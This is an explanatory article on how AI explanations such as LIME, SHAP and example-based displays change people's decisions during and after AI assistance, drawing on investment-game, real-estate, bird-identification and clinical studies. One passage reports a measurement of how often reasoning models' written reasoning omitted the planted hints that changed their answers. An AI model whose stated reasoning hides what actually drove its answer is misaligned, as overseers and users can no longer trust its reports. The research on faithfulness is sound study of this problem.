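# How AI explanations change human decisions, in the case explained and in later ones

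## What does an AI explanation show, and how is its effect on people measured?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives an answer on a case and a person makes the decision. For example, a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and a loan officer grants or refuses the loan. Or an image classifier names the bird in a photograph, and a birdwatcher accepts the name or looks again. The system's answer is called the AI advice, or an opaque prediction when nothing else comes with it. The advice often comes with an explanation, which is any text, chart or set of pictures meant to show why the system gave this answer on this case.

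Explanations spread largely for reasons of accountability. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) describes how modern machine-learning models predict well but are hard to interpret, and how developers and lawmakers began to ask for meaningful reasons. Research on users mostly measured whether explanations made people trust the system and rely on it. Bauer and colleagues raised the further possibility that an explanation could show loan officers patterns in the data that none of them knew about. They imagine a credit model that depends heavily on how applicants charge their smartphones. An officer who sees this often enough may start judging applicants by their charging habits without the system, and may even judge people outside work that way, such as a daughter's new boyfriend.

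### Kinds of explanation

A feature-based explanation lists how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and each has a weight that a doctor can compare with her own knowledge.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. In a bird-identification experiment reported in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) gave some participants the three stored photographs closest to the bird in question, as measured by a similarity score. Other participants got a natural-language explanation, such as a sentence about a Magnolia Warbler's yellow belly, striped breast and grey head.

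A contrastive explanation gives the reasons a system chose P (the fact) rather than Q (the foil), a plausible alternative. If a system recommends swimming to someone with a bad knee, and most people would have picked running, a contrastive explanation covers only the differences between the two, such as the strain on the joint. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, use a second model to predict the foil, so that the explanation addresses the answer a person would probably have given. They warn against confusing contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output ("with €300 more income, the bank would have approved the loan"). The distinction is less clear when only two answers are possible.

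### How LIME and SHAP compute contributions

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing feature-based explanations. Both require only running a model on inputs and recording its outputs, so they work on almost any model.

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". *LIME*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, demonstrates it on a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a classifier marks as spam with a probability of 0.99. The procedure runs as follows:

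1. Make many altered copies of the comment by deleting words at random.
2. Run every copy through the classifier and record the spam probability.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. A copy that lacks one of the seven words gets a weight of 0.86, and a copy that lacks three gets 0.57.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the copies, so that close copies count for more. Its coefficients are the explanation.

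In the chapter's sample, every copy that keeps "channel!" scores 0.99 and every copy without it scores 0.17, so the linear model gives "channel!" a large positive weight and "visit" a weight of zero. If f is the original model, g the linear one and π(z) the closeness of copy z to the original text, LIME chooses the g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², usually with a cap on the number of features. For tables of numbers, LIME draws new values at random instead of deleting words. LIME's weak point is that nobody has a good rule for how wide a neighbourhood to use when measuring closeness, and Molnar shows that a different width can turn a positive contribution into a negative one. Repeating the random sampling can also change the result.

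*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses an idea from cooperative game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features of the case, and the payout is the gap between the prediction for this case and the average prediction.

Take an apartment in the city centre with a balcony. The numbers here are illustrative.

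| Features of this apartment in use | Predicted price |
|---|---|
| None (average over all apartments) | €300,000 |
| Central location only | €360,000 |
| Balcony only | €310,000 |
| Central location and balcony | €390,000 |

If the location comes first, it raises the predicted price by €60,000, and the balcony then adds €30,000. If the balcony comes first, it adds €10,000, and the location then adds €80,000. The order matters because this model adds more for a balcony in the centre. SHAP averages over both orders, which gives the location €70,000 and the balcony €20,000. The average price plus these two contributions equals the prediction exactly (€300,000 + €70,000 + €20,000 = €390,000).

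With p features, the contribution of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other features and v(S) is the model's average output when it has only the features in S. To leave a feature out, the usual software fills in values from other apartments in the data, as *Shapley Values*, another chapter of Molnar's book, explains. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice programs sample them. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values combine three properties: the contributions sum to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose influence in the model grows never gets a smaller share. LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee the first or the third, though Lundberg and Lee also derived a weighting of the copies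 with which the linear fit recovers Shapley values.

These numbers describe a model's behaviour relative to a particular set of reference data. The €20,000 is not what an owner would gain by building a balcony, nor how much the prediction would drop if engineers retrained the model without that column. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. That explanation is informative about the model but tells us nothing about religion. A person who reads "balcony: +€20,000" as a fact about the housing market makes an inference that the mathematics does not support, and much of the research on explanations concerns what happens when people make that inference.

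### Following advice, weighing facts, changing beliefs

The easiest effect to observe is whether people follow the AI's advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with advice that was right in 11 cases. The researchers logged every choice and did not tell participants how they had done. Such records can show both overreliance, which means following wrong advice, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that people often make both mistakes.

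A person may agree with an AI system because both reached the same answer independently, so agreement alone doesn't show that the advice influenced the person. Morrison and colleagues therefore asked people to identify each bird both before and after seeing the advice, which also let them compute formal rates of appropriate reliance. However, asking for an answer first alters the behaviour it is meant to measure. Buçinca and colleagues report from earlier work that making people commit to an answer before seeing the advice reduces overreliance, and that people tend to dislike it.

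An explanation can also change how a person weighs the facts of the present case, which Bauer and colleagues call situational information processing. Two loan officers may refuse the same applicant for different reasons, one because of a low income and the other because of phone-charging habits. Researchers detect such differences by collecting many decisions and using regression to estimate how strongly each feature predicts them. A feature's coefficient is its weight. Bauer and colleagues estimated these weights for people who chose whether to invest money with strangers.

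Another approach is to ask people what they based their decisions on. In the fact-checking experiment of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported whether each decision drew on the AI's verdict, its stated certainty, its explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. Such answers are useful but not very reliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues had 200 people learn to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted charts. Some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

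The most lasting effect of an explanation is a change in the person's mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the features of a case relate to the outcome. This change appears when the person decides later cases without the AI. If it also alters decisions in a different domain, where nobody used the AI system, the effect is called a spillover.

### Testing for a change that lasts

The decisions people make while they can see an explanation cannot show that their beliefs have changed. A loan officer may treat the displayed contributions as instructions for this applicant and forget them by the next. So researchers need an unaided test, a set of cases that people decide without AI, both before and after the period of working with it. Bauer and colleagues had their investors make ten decisions alone, then twenty with AI advice, and then the original ten again in a random order. The investors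 received no feedback between decisions, so they could not learn from their results.

A before-and-after comparison also needs a control group that sees the same predictions without explanations, so that the two groups differ only in the explanations. Without one, a change between the two tests could come from tiredness or practice. People may also learn from the predictions themselves. Someone who keeps seeing high prices predicted for apartments with balconies can work out, without any explanation, that balconies matter.

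An experiment whose control group has no AI measures the effect of having an AI assistant as a whole, and cannot isolate the effect of its explanations. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people worked through 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while 318 did the same problems without it. Both groups solved three problems alone beforehand and three more afterwards. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar, which contained worked solutions its members had already seen, and removed it before the final problems so that both groups lost something from the screen at the same time. Explanation experiments could take the same precaution.

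Difference-in-differences is the standard way to analyse a before-and-after design with a control group. In an invented example, participants state, without help, how much a balcony adds to the price of an apartment.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque predictions | €10,000 | €12,000 | +€2,000 |
| Predictions with explanations | €11,000 | €19,000 | +€8,000 |

The estimated effect of the explanations is €8,000 − €2,000 = €6,000. Comparing only the two "after" figures would give €7,000, which includes the €1,000 by which the groups differed at the start. Using only the change in the group with explanations would give €8,000, which includes the €2,000 change that seems to happen without them. In a regression on individual decisions, this estimate is the coefficient on the product of the feature, an indicator for the later test, and an indicator for the explanation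 group.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without explanations both groups would have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes this plausible. Bauer and colleagues also compared the groups' weights at the first stage and found no significant differences. However, four borrower traits had a significant weight in only one of the groups, and Bauer and colleagues chose not to interpret the results for those traits. Similar starting weights do not prove that the trends would have been parallel, so the comparison is best read as a check on whether random assignment happened to produce groups that already differed.

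### Wrong explanations and unfaithful ones

An explanation can be bad in two separate ways. A wrong explanation contains a factual error or does not fit the answer it accompanies. An unfaithful explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer, even if everything it says about the case is true. For example, a text generator that has learned to imitate human explanations may correctly mention a warbler's yellow belly when the classifier actually responded to the leaves in the background, which makes the explanation right but unfaithful. An explanation can also be wrong but faithful, as when a classifier mistakes a shadow for a black wing and the explanation reports a black wing.

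Users can sometimes catch a factual error, but they can hardly ever tell when an explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents the model's reasoning. As Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. People instead judge its plausibility, or how convincing it seems. Better performance by users does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better with it because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

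Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and later measurements fit this view. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints that changed the answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The share of these cases in which the written reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Baer and colleagues, who call faithfulness "correctness", varied it directly by shifting the highlighted region of a chart away from the part that determined the decision. When the two overlapped fully, participants correctly predicted 69% of the simulated AI's decisions, compared with 50% expected from guessing. At 85% overlap they predicted 62.5%, a drop too uncertain to interpret, and at 70% and 55% they were close to guessing. The task measured how well people understood the AI, not how well they made their own decisions, but the results suggest that moderately unfaithful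 explanations can lose most of their informative value while looking the same.

Experiments on wrong explanations usually vary the quality of the advice and the quality of the explanation independently. Morrison and colleagues did this with bird identification. Each explanation was a set of three example pictures, which they counted as right if all three showed the species the AI had named. The wrong explanations in the table come from their materials, and the right ones were constructed for the same birds using their rule.

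| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | Nashville Warbler, correctly named, with three pictures of Nashville Warblers | Nashville Warbler, correctly named, with pictures of a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart |
| **Wrong advice** | Tennessee Warbler, named as an Orange-crowned Warbler, with three pictures of Orange-crowned Warblers | Tennessee Warbler, named as an Orange-crowned Warbler, with three pictures of Tennessee Warblers |

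Underreliance can occur only when the advice is right and overreliance only when it is wrong, so an explanation that only makes people agree more will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance. An explanation is called "right" here if it fits the advice, even when the advice is wrong. If the AI mistakes a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, the "right" explanation, three pictures of Orange-crowned Warblers, supports the mistake. "Wrong" pictures of Tennessee Warblers would show an attentive birdwatcher the true species.

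Each participant saw three birds of each combination, twelve in all, so half of the advice was wrong. The same AI was right about 86% of the time on the 1,864 test images the researchers drew from. Someone who relied on it as much as its usual accuracy warranted would have relied on it too much in the experiment.

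## How does an explanation change the way people weigh information in the case at hand?

Research on this question began with the first of two studies by Bauer and colleagues. In it, 607 laypeople played an investment game online with help from an AI system that predicted whether a stranger would pay them back. Some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw explanations of them.

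### The investment game

In each round, the participant received 10 monetary units and read a short profile of a borrower. If she kept the money, both players earned 10 units. If she invested it, the borrower had 30 units and could either keep them all or repay 10, which the experimenters doubled so that she earned 20. A participant who cares only about her expected earnings should invest whenever she thinks the probability of repayment, p, is above 0.5, because 20 × p is then greater than 10.

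All the participants were investors. The borrowers came from an earlier field study, where they had already decided whether to repay, so they could not react to anything an investor did. Each profile listed ten traits: gender, competitiveness, patience, older siblings, younger siblings and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Bauer and colleagues chose traits that people would have few firm beliefs about in this setting.

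Between the two unaided tests, investors made decisions on twenty new borrowers with the AI's help. Both groups saw the same predictions of whether each borrower would repay. The explanation group also saw the LIME contributions as coloured bars, one for each trait, with longer bars for larger contributions. The model was trained on 1,054 records from the same field study and used the same ten traits that the investors saw. Participants knew this, so they had no reason to think the AI had extra information about a borrower.

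### How the weights changed

Before they had any help, investors relied on agreeableness far more than on any other trait. Opaque predictions reduced the weight they gave the traits by 63.6% on average, although only the reductions for agreeableness, patience and older siblings were statistically significant. A plausible reason is that someone who accepts the AI's answer has less need to work one out from the profile.

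Explanations had a different effect. They moved the weights in the direction of the bars, over and above whatever the predictions did:

| | What the bars showed | Effect of explanations on its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strongly lowers the predicted chance of repayment | +240.0% |
| Patience | Strongly raises it | +94.6% |
| Agreeableness | Hardly matters | −44.7% |
| The AI's prediction itself | (no bar) | −26.8% |

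The percentages are relative to weights of very different sizes, so the 240% does not mean competitiveness mattered several times as much as everything else. We also can't tell from the regression why investors became warier of competitive borrowers. They may have thought such borrowers want money for themselves, or want to end up with more than the other player.

The last row of the table shows that when a prediction favoured the borrower, people who could see the reasons for it were less likely to follow it than people who could not. Both groups expected the AI to be right about 71% of the time, so those who saw the reasons did not think it was worse. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the bars explaining the prediction drew attention away from it.

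### How one trait can defeat a better prediction

Without the AI, the two groups made the payoff-maximising decision about equally often, 60.3% and 60.7% of the time. With its help, the group that saw only predictions improved to 63.1%, while the group that also saw explanations fell to 57.5%, even though the AI's predictions about borrowers were right 69.3% of the time.

Bauer and colleagues traced the loss to the most competitive borrowers, and specifically to cases where the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay:

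| When the AI predicted repayment | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Most competitive borrowers: investors overruled the AI | 21.2% | 46.5% |
| Most competitive borrowers: investors chose correctly | 78.9% | 53.5% |
| Other borrowers: investors overruled the AI | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Other borrowers: investors chose correctly | 71.1% | 69.6% |

For the most competitive borrowers, the share of correct choices almost exactly equals the share of investors who followed the AI, as one would expect if these predictions were practically always right. Such accuracy is plausible because if the model predicts repayment despite a large deduction for competitiveness, the borrower's other traits must be strongly favourable.

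Suppose, for example, that the calculation for a borrower starts at a 65% chance of repayment. Patience adds 10 percentage points, competitiveness subtracts 18, and the remaining eight traits together add 5. The result is 62%, so the AI predicts repayment and investing is the better choice. But an investor looking at the bars sees one very long bar that counts against the borrower. If she takes it as a reason to doubt the prediction and deducts another 18 points, she arrives at 44% and decides not to invest. She has counted competitiveness twice, because the 62% already included that deduction.

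She could also go wrong by looking at the longest bar and ignoring several shorter ones that together outweigh it. The investment data record only choices, so they cannot show which of these two mistakes people made, but people seem to read bar charts selectively. In interviews reported in *CoAX* (2026), participants used such charts to work out which of two labels an AI would choose. They often looked only at the largest bars and considered the smaller ones when the total was close to zero. One participant judged by which colour there was more of. A few found the bars confusing and went back to judging cases as they would without an explanation.

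Competitiveness alone was also a poor guide to repayment. The most competitive borrowers repaid in 77.4% of cases and the others in 79.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trait was useful to the model in combination with other traits, but an investor who concluded simply that "competitive people don't repay" was wrong. Participants had leaned towards this belief before they saw any explanation, and they kept giving competitiveness extra weight after the explanations were gone.

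The shift in weights is a firmer result than the drop in accuracy, because the size of the drop depends on how many borrowers were honest. Nearly 80% repaid, so an investor who trusted everybody would have chosen correctly more often than either group or the AI, and anything that made people more suspicious cost them money. If most borrowers had been dishonest, the same overreaction to competitiveness would probably have done less harm and might even have helped.

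### Do people read explanations at all?

The investors' weights moved, so they must have taken in something from the bars, but this doesn't mean people usually read explanations closely. The experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* started as a study of trust, and its designers assumed that participants would look at every explanation in detail. To catch inattentive participants, they hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the incorrect answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

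The rest of the data do not fit well with the idea that the participants were careless. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than twenty seconds, perhaps because people spend longer on hard cases. The hidden instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. So they seem to have used explanations mainly to settle disagreements.

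When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time, and the format of the explanation appeared to matter a lot. All the explanations showed how much each feature mattered. Compared with no explanation, coloured highlights in the data table made little clear difference, while a bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and a written description multiplied them by 6.5. These estimates are very imprecise (the 95% interval for the written description runs from about 2 to 22). The highlights were also tested in an earlier round of the study, which calculated the features' contributions differently, so format may not be the only cause.

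An explanation could be more persuasive without being more useful. Text explanations changed the minds of people with no previous experience of AI but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. These readers switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

### Where clinicians look

Eye-tracking is a better guide to what people look at than time spent on a screen, because a long text takes longer to read whether or not the reader thinks about it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation beside it, and then confirmed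 or changed their doses. Some of the recommendations were unsafe.

The doctors' eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference too uncertain to interpret with so few doctors. How much the doctors looked at an explanation also had no correlation with how useful they said it was. The experiment provides no sign that explanations helped the doctors catch unsafe recommendations, as they are supposed to, but it was too small to rule this out.

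Results from other medical tasks are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists made more accurate diagnoses when the AI explained its advice than when it gave the advice alone. They also looked at more points on the screen when a case was complex or the AI contradicted them, which fits the finding that disagreement makes people more attentive.

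The design of the explanation may determine whether this attention goes to the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI advice was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that named the region to check and the visual signs to look for there. The card did not contain a diagnosis, confidence score or heatmap, so participants had to go back to the X-ray to use it.

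| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements between the AI's answer and the X-ray, per case | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Participants rejected the wrong advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Han and colleagues do not treat the last row as evidence of better diagnosis, and they note that looking back and forth could reflect uncertainty as well as checking. Still, the card changed what people did with the case in front of them, most of all when the advice was wrong. A bar chart of contributions gives people much less to check, because a loan officer cannot tell from an applicant's file whether "income: −12%" is right.

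### What people think while they use an explanation

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud, which can reveal what someone makes of an explanation in a way that eye movements do not. Half of them judged from census profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had. Everyone decided 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the AI's predictions, six of which were wrong. Eight of the predictions came with LIME explanations. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

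"Intuition" here means any belief or rule of thumb that a person brings to the decision. Chen and colleagues found that people used theirs to overrule the AI in three ways:

- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and so ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- They disagreed with the role of a feature in the explanation, for example because it gave too little weight to age compared with education.
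- They noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable on this case, such as wrong predictions for both of the similar cases.

People without a strong opinion about the answer studied the explanation more closely. They tended to go along with the AI if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or couldn't make sense of it.

| Share of correct decisions | Alone | With LIME | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
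| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone was right on 62.5% of these cases, so only seeing similar cases made people clearly more accurate than both the AI alone and people alone. The recordings suggest that LIME interfered with people's own thinking. In the profession task it coloured words in the biography, and one participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the text. When people had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer about 42% of the time with LIME, compared with 50% in the income task and 75% in the profession task when they saw similar cases.

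Participants abandoned a correct answer in eight income cases with LIME explanations. In five of these, they admitted to having little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they found the explanation agreeable after considering only some of the features. In the profession task, participants gave up a correct answer ten times, including four when they disagreed with the explanation.

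LIME occasionally caused the opposite mistake too. In six of the 95 cases where both the AI and the participant had been right, the participant switched to a wrong answer, mostly because they objected to a detail such as the exact weight of one feature. This never happened when participants were shown similar cases instead. As with the investors and competitive borrowers, disagreeing with one part of the explanation led people to reject a correct prediction.

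These numbers come from a small group, most of whom had experience with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. They had no condition with predictions without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether LIME was worse than no explanation. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is also not quite even, because similar cases come with true answers, while LIME describes only the model. Still, people must have done some reasoning to reach 71% accuracy, since copying the answer of the nearest case would have given about 60%.

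### Doubting one's own judgement

An explanation might also affect a decision by changing how confident people are in themselves. Their sense of how likely they are to be right is part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes all three researchers from the investment study, tested this effect. The team asked 149 German real-estate agents to estimate the listing prices of four apartments each. For each apartment, the agent chose in advance whether to use her own estimate or the AI's, without seeing the AI's prediction.

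Before they started, some of the agents studied plots of how each feature, such as living space, affected the AI's predictions in general. This is called a global explanation, while a local explanation covers a single prediction. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price. Agents without the plots expected to be right 54.2% of the time but were right 10.8% of the time. Agents with the plots expected to be right 43.7% of the time and were right 14.4% of the time. They were still far too confident, but less so, and they handed 54% of the apartments to the AI, compared with 41% for agents without the plots. The average error in the final prices was about €184,000 with the plots and €335,000 without them. Handing over every apartment would have reduced it further, to about €114,000.

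The agents became better at recognising which apartments they would get wrong, but they did not seem to become better at pricing. For one of the four apartments, they had to choose between pricing it themselves and leaving it to the AI before seeing any details. When they chose to price it themselves, the plots made no difference to their errors. Von Zahn and colleagues also found no change in how the agents weighed an apartment's features, although four prices per person are not much data for detecting a modest shift.

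A second experiment, in which finance and insurance workers predicted whether people would repay loans, produced similar results. Participants overestimated their own accuracy by 11.8 percentage points without the plots and by 4.2 points with them. Confidence fell mainly among those who said the AI's approach differed from their own. The fall was larger for difficult loans, but the plots also lowered confidence on easy ones, from 69.8% to 66.2%, even though people could judge about 80% of those correctly without help.

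Explanations of the same general type made investors overrule good predictions in one experiment and made professionals hand more decisions to the AI in another. Von Zahn and colleagues think the difference may lie in the kind of explanation and in how people worked with the AI. The investors saw a new set of bars for every borrower, next to a prediction they could accept or reject. The agents and finance workers saw the overall pattern once, and afterwards had no individual prediction to dispute. The experiments also used different tasks and participants, so finding out which of these differences matters would take a study that varies them separately.

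## Do the changes last after the explanations are gone, and do they spread to other decisions?

After twenty decisions with the AI, the investors in the game run by Bauer and colleagues went back to deciding alone. They judged the same ten borrowers as at the start, though nobody told them so. People who had seen explanations along with the predictions now weighed the borrowers' traits differently than they had at first, while people who had seen only predictions weighed them much as before.

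| Trait | Effect of explanations on its weight while they were visible | Effect afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | −44.7% | No significant change |

About three-fifths of the shift in the weight investors gave to competitiveness and patience remained after the bars were gone. This comparison is rough because the two columns come from regressions with different control variables. Investors went back to giving agreeableness its old weight, perhaps because its short bar had contradicted something they firmly believed. The pattern was the same when Bauer and colleagues left out people who had always or never invested.

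The investors who had seen explanations also ended up worse at the game. They made the payoff-maximising decision 60.7% of the time at the start and 56.5% in this final stage, while those who had seen only predictions improved from 60.3% to 62.7%. The difference between the two changes was 6.6 percentage points.

Part of the loss again came from the most competitive borrowers. At the start, investors had put money into 56.3% of them. In the final stage, people who had seen explanations invested in only 44.7%, while people who had seen only predictions invested in 54.7%. Both groups invested in about 68% of the other borrowers, but the explanation group was still right less often (59.5% compared with 62.8%). So these investors had also become worse at telling the remaining borrowers apart, possibly because they were paying attention to fewer traits. Bauer and colleagues observe that after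 the explanations, people largely stopped using seven of the ten traits and gave noticeable weight only to competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

These results are only indirect evidence about beliefs. An investor who turns down competitive borrowers more often may have become more certain that competitive people keep the money, or may have got into the habit of looking at competitiveness first in the profile. Bauer and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which people stated their beliefs as numbers.

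### Experts state their beliefs in euros

The participants were 153 members of the German real-estate industry with an average of 13.8 years' experience. They estimated listing prices per square metre for real apartments, and their pay depended on how well they did. Each apartment came with ten characteristics, but only three of them varied: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and whether the district's share of Green voters was below, at or above the city average. The study had four stages:

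1. Each expert priced four apartments without help. Starting from the average price of €9,600, the expert set a slider for each of the three characteristics to show how much it added or subtracted, anywhere from −€2,500 to +€2,500.
2. Each expert priced eight other apartments by typing in a price. One group had no help, another saw the AI's predicted price, and a third saw the predicted price and the SHAP value of each of the three characteristics in euros.
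3. Everyone priced the four apartments from the first stage again, with sliders and without help.
4. Everyone priced one last apartment, in a different city, without help.

The AI was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained on 4,975 listings and explained 72% of the variation in prices of apartments not in that data. As in the investment game, participants did not find out how accurate they or the AI had been.

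Between the first and third stages, experts who had seen explanations changed each stated contribution by €299 on average, compared with €165 for those who had seen only predictions and €166 for those who had worked without help. The last group had received no new information, so its changes show how imprecisely even professionals state such beliefs. Explanations added about €134, an effect that is statistically clear but small in money terms, at 1.4% of the average price per square metre.

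### How far beliefs moved towards the explanations

An average change of €299 doesn't reveal whether people moved towards the SHAP values or away from them. To find out, Bauer and colleagues used a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 to describe how members of a group adjust to one another's opinions. It treats a new belief as a weighted average:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

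The weight a ranges from 0, where the expert fully adopts the SHAP value, to 1, where the expert keeps the earlier belief. Suppose an expert believes that a high share of Green voters adds €200 per square metre, and then sees SHAP values of about €652, the study's average for such districts. If a is 0.75, the new belief is 0.75 × €200 + 0.25 × €652 = €313.

Bauer and colleagues then estimated the two weights from 1,836 pairs of earlier and later beliefs. Their regression does not force the weights to add up to one. Combining its published coefficients gives the following weights for each group:

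| | Weight on the old belief | Weight on the SHAP value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.782 | 0.033 | 0.815 |
| Opaque predictions | 0.755 | 0.116 | 0.871 |
| Predictions with explanations | 0.515 | 0.365 | 0.880 |

Participants who saw explanations put 0.24 less weight on their old belief and 0.25 more on the SHAP value than those who saw opaque predictions. Bauer and colleagues report this as a shift of roughly 25 percentage points towards the explanation.

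In DeGroot's model the weights should add up to one, but they don't in any of the groups. The experts without help had no explanation to move towards, so the model implies a weight of 1 on their old belief, but the estimate is 0.782. Random error in the slider settings could account for much of this gap, because noise in someone's first answer weakens its relationship to the second. The regression also contains other terms, such as a separate constant for each expert. The differences between the groups are therefore safer to rely on than the weights themselves, and a weight of 0.365 does not mean that experts "believed the AI 36.5%".

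Some experts may also have been remembering numbers rather than changing their minds. They had to set a slider for the value of a balcony soon after seeing a figure for it in euros, and someone with no better idea might repeat that figure. And estimates closer to the SHAP values are not necessarily more accurate. The last apartment is a better test of whether beliefs changed, because no expert had seen SHAP values for its city.

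### An apartment in another city

This apartment was in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany where wages are considerably lower and politics less liberal than in Frankfurt or Cologne. The AI's training data contained no apartments from Chemnitz, and Bauer and colleagues checked that the best predictors of prices there were considerably different. They argue that estate agents know about this divide and so should hesitate before applying a pattern from Frankfurt.

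The experts nevertheless seem to have applied what they had seen about Green voters:

| Average estimate for the Chemnitz apartment, per square metre | No help | Opaque predictions | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with a low share of Green voters | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| District with a high share of Green voters | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |
| Difference | +€479 | −€541 | +€2,952 |

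The direction fits the explanations, in which a high share of Green voters had added about €652 and a low share had subtracted about €613. In districts with few Green voters, the explanation group's estimates differed significantly from those of both other groups (p < 0.05). The evidence is weaker in districts with many Green voters (p < 0.1). Most of the effect came from experts whose stated beliefs about Green voters had changed a lot, as one would expect if experts applied what they had come to believe in one city to the other. However, experts decided for themselves how much to change their beliefs, so those who changed a lot may also have differed in other ways.

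The effect is suspiciously large. According to the explanations, the gap between districts with many and few Green voters was €652 + €613 = €1,265. An expert who fully accepted this and applied it unchanged to Chemnitz would have estimated the same gap there. The explanation group's gap was €2,952, more than twice as large, even though its members had moved only part of the way towards the SHAP values and everyone estimated Chemnitz to be a cheaper market.

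Chance probably explains some of this. The 59 people in the explanation group each priced only one apartment in Chemnitz, so each average in the last column is based on about 30 people at most. In groups this small, only large differences can reach statistical significance, and those that do tend to be overestimates. In the opaque group the sign was reversed, with experts pricing the greener district €541 lower, which also suggests how much these averages can vary by chance. The results are good evidence that explanations moved estimates in Chemnitz in the predicted direction, but they give a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

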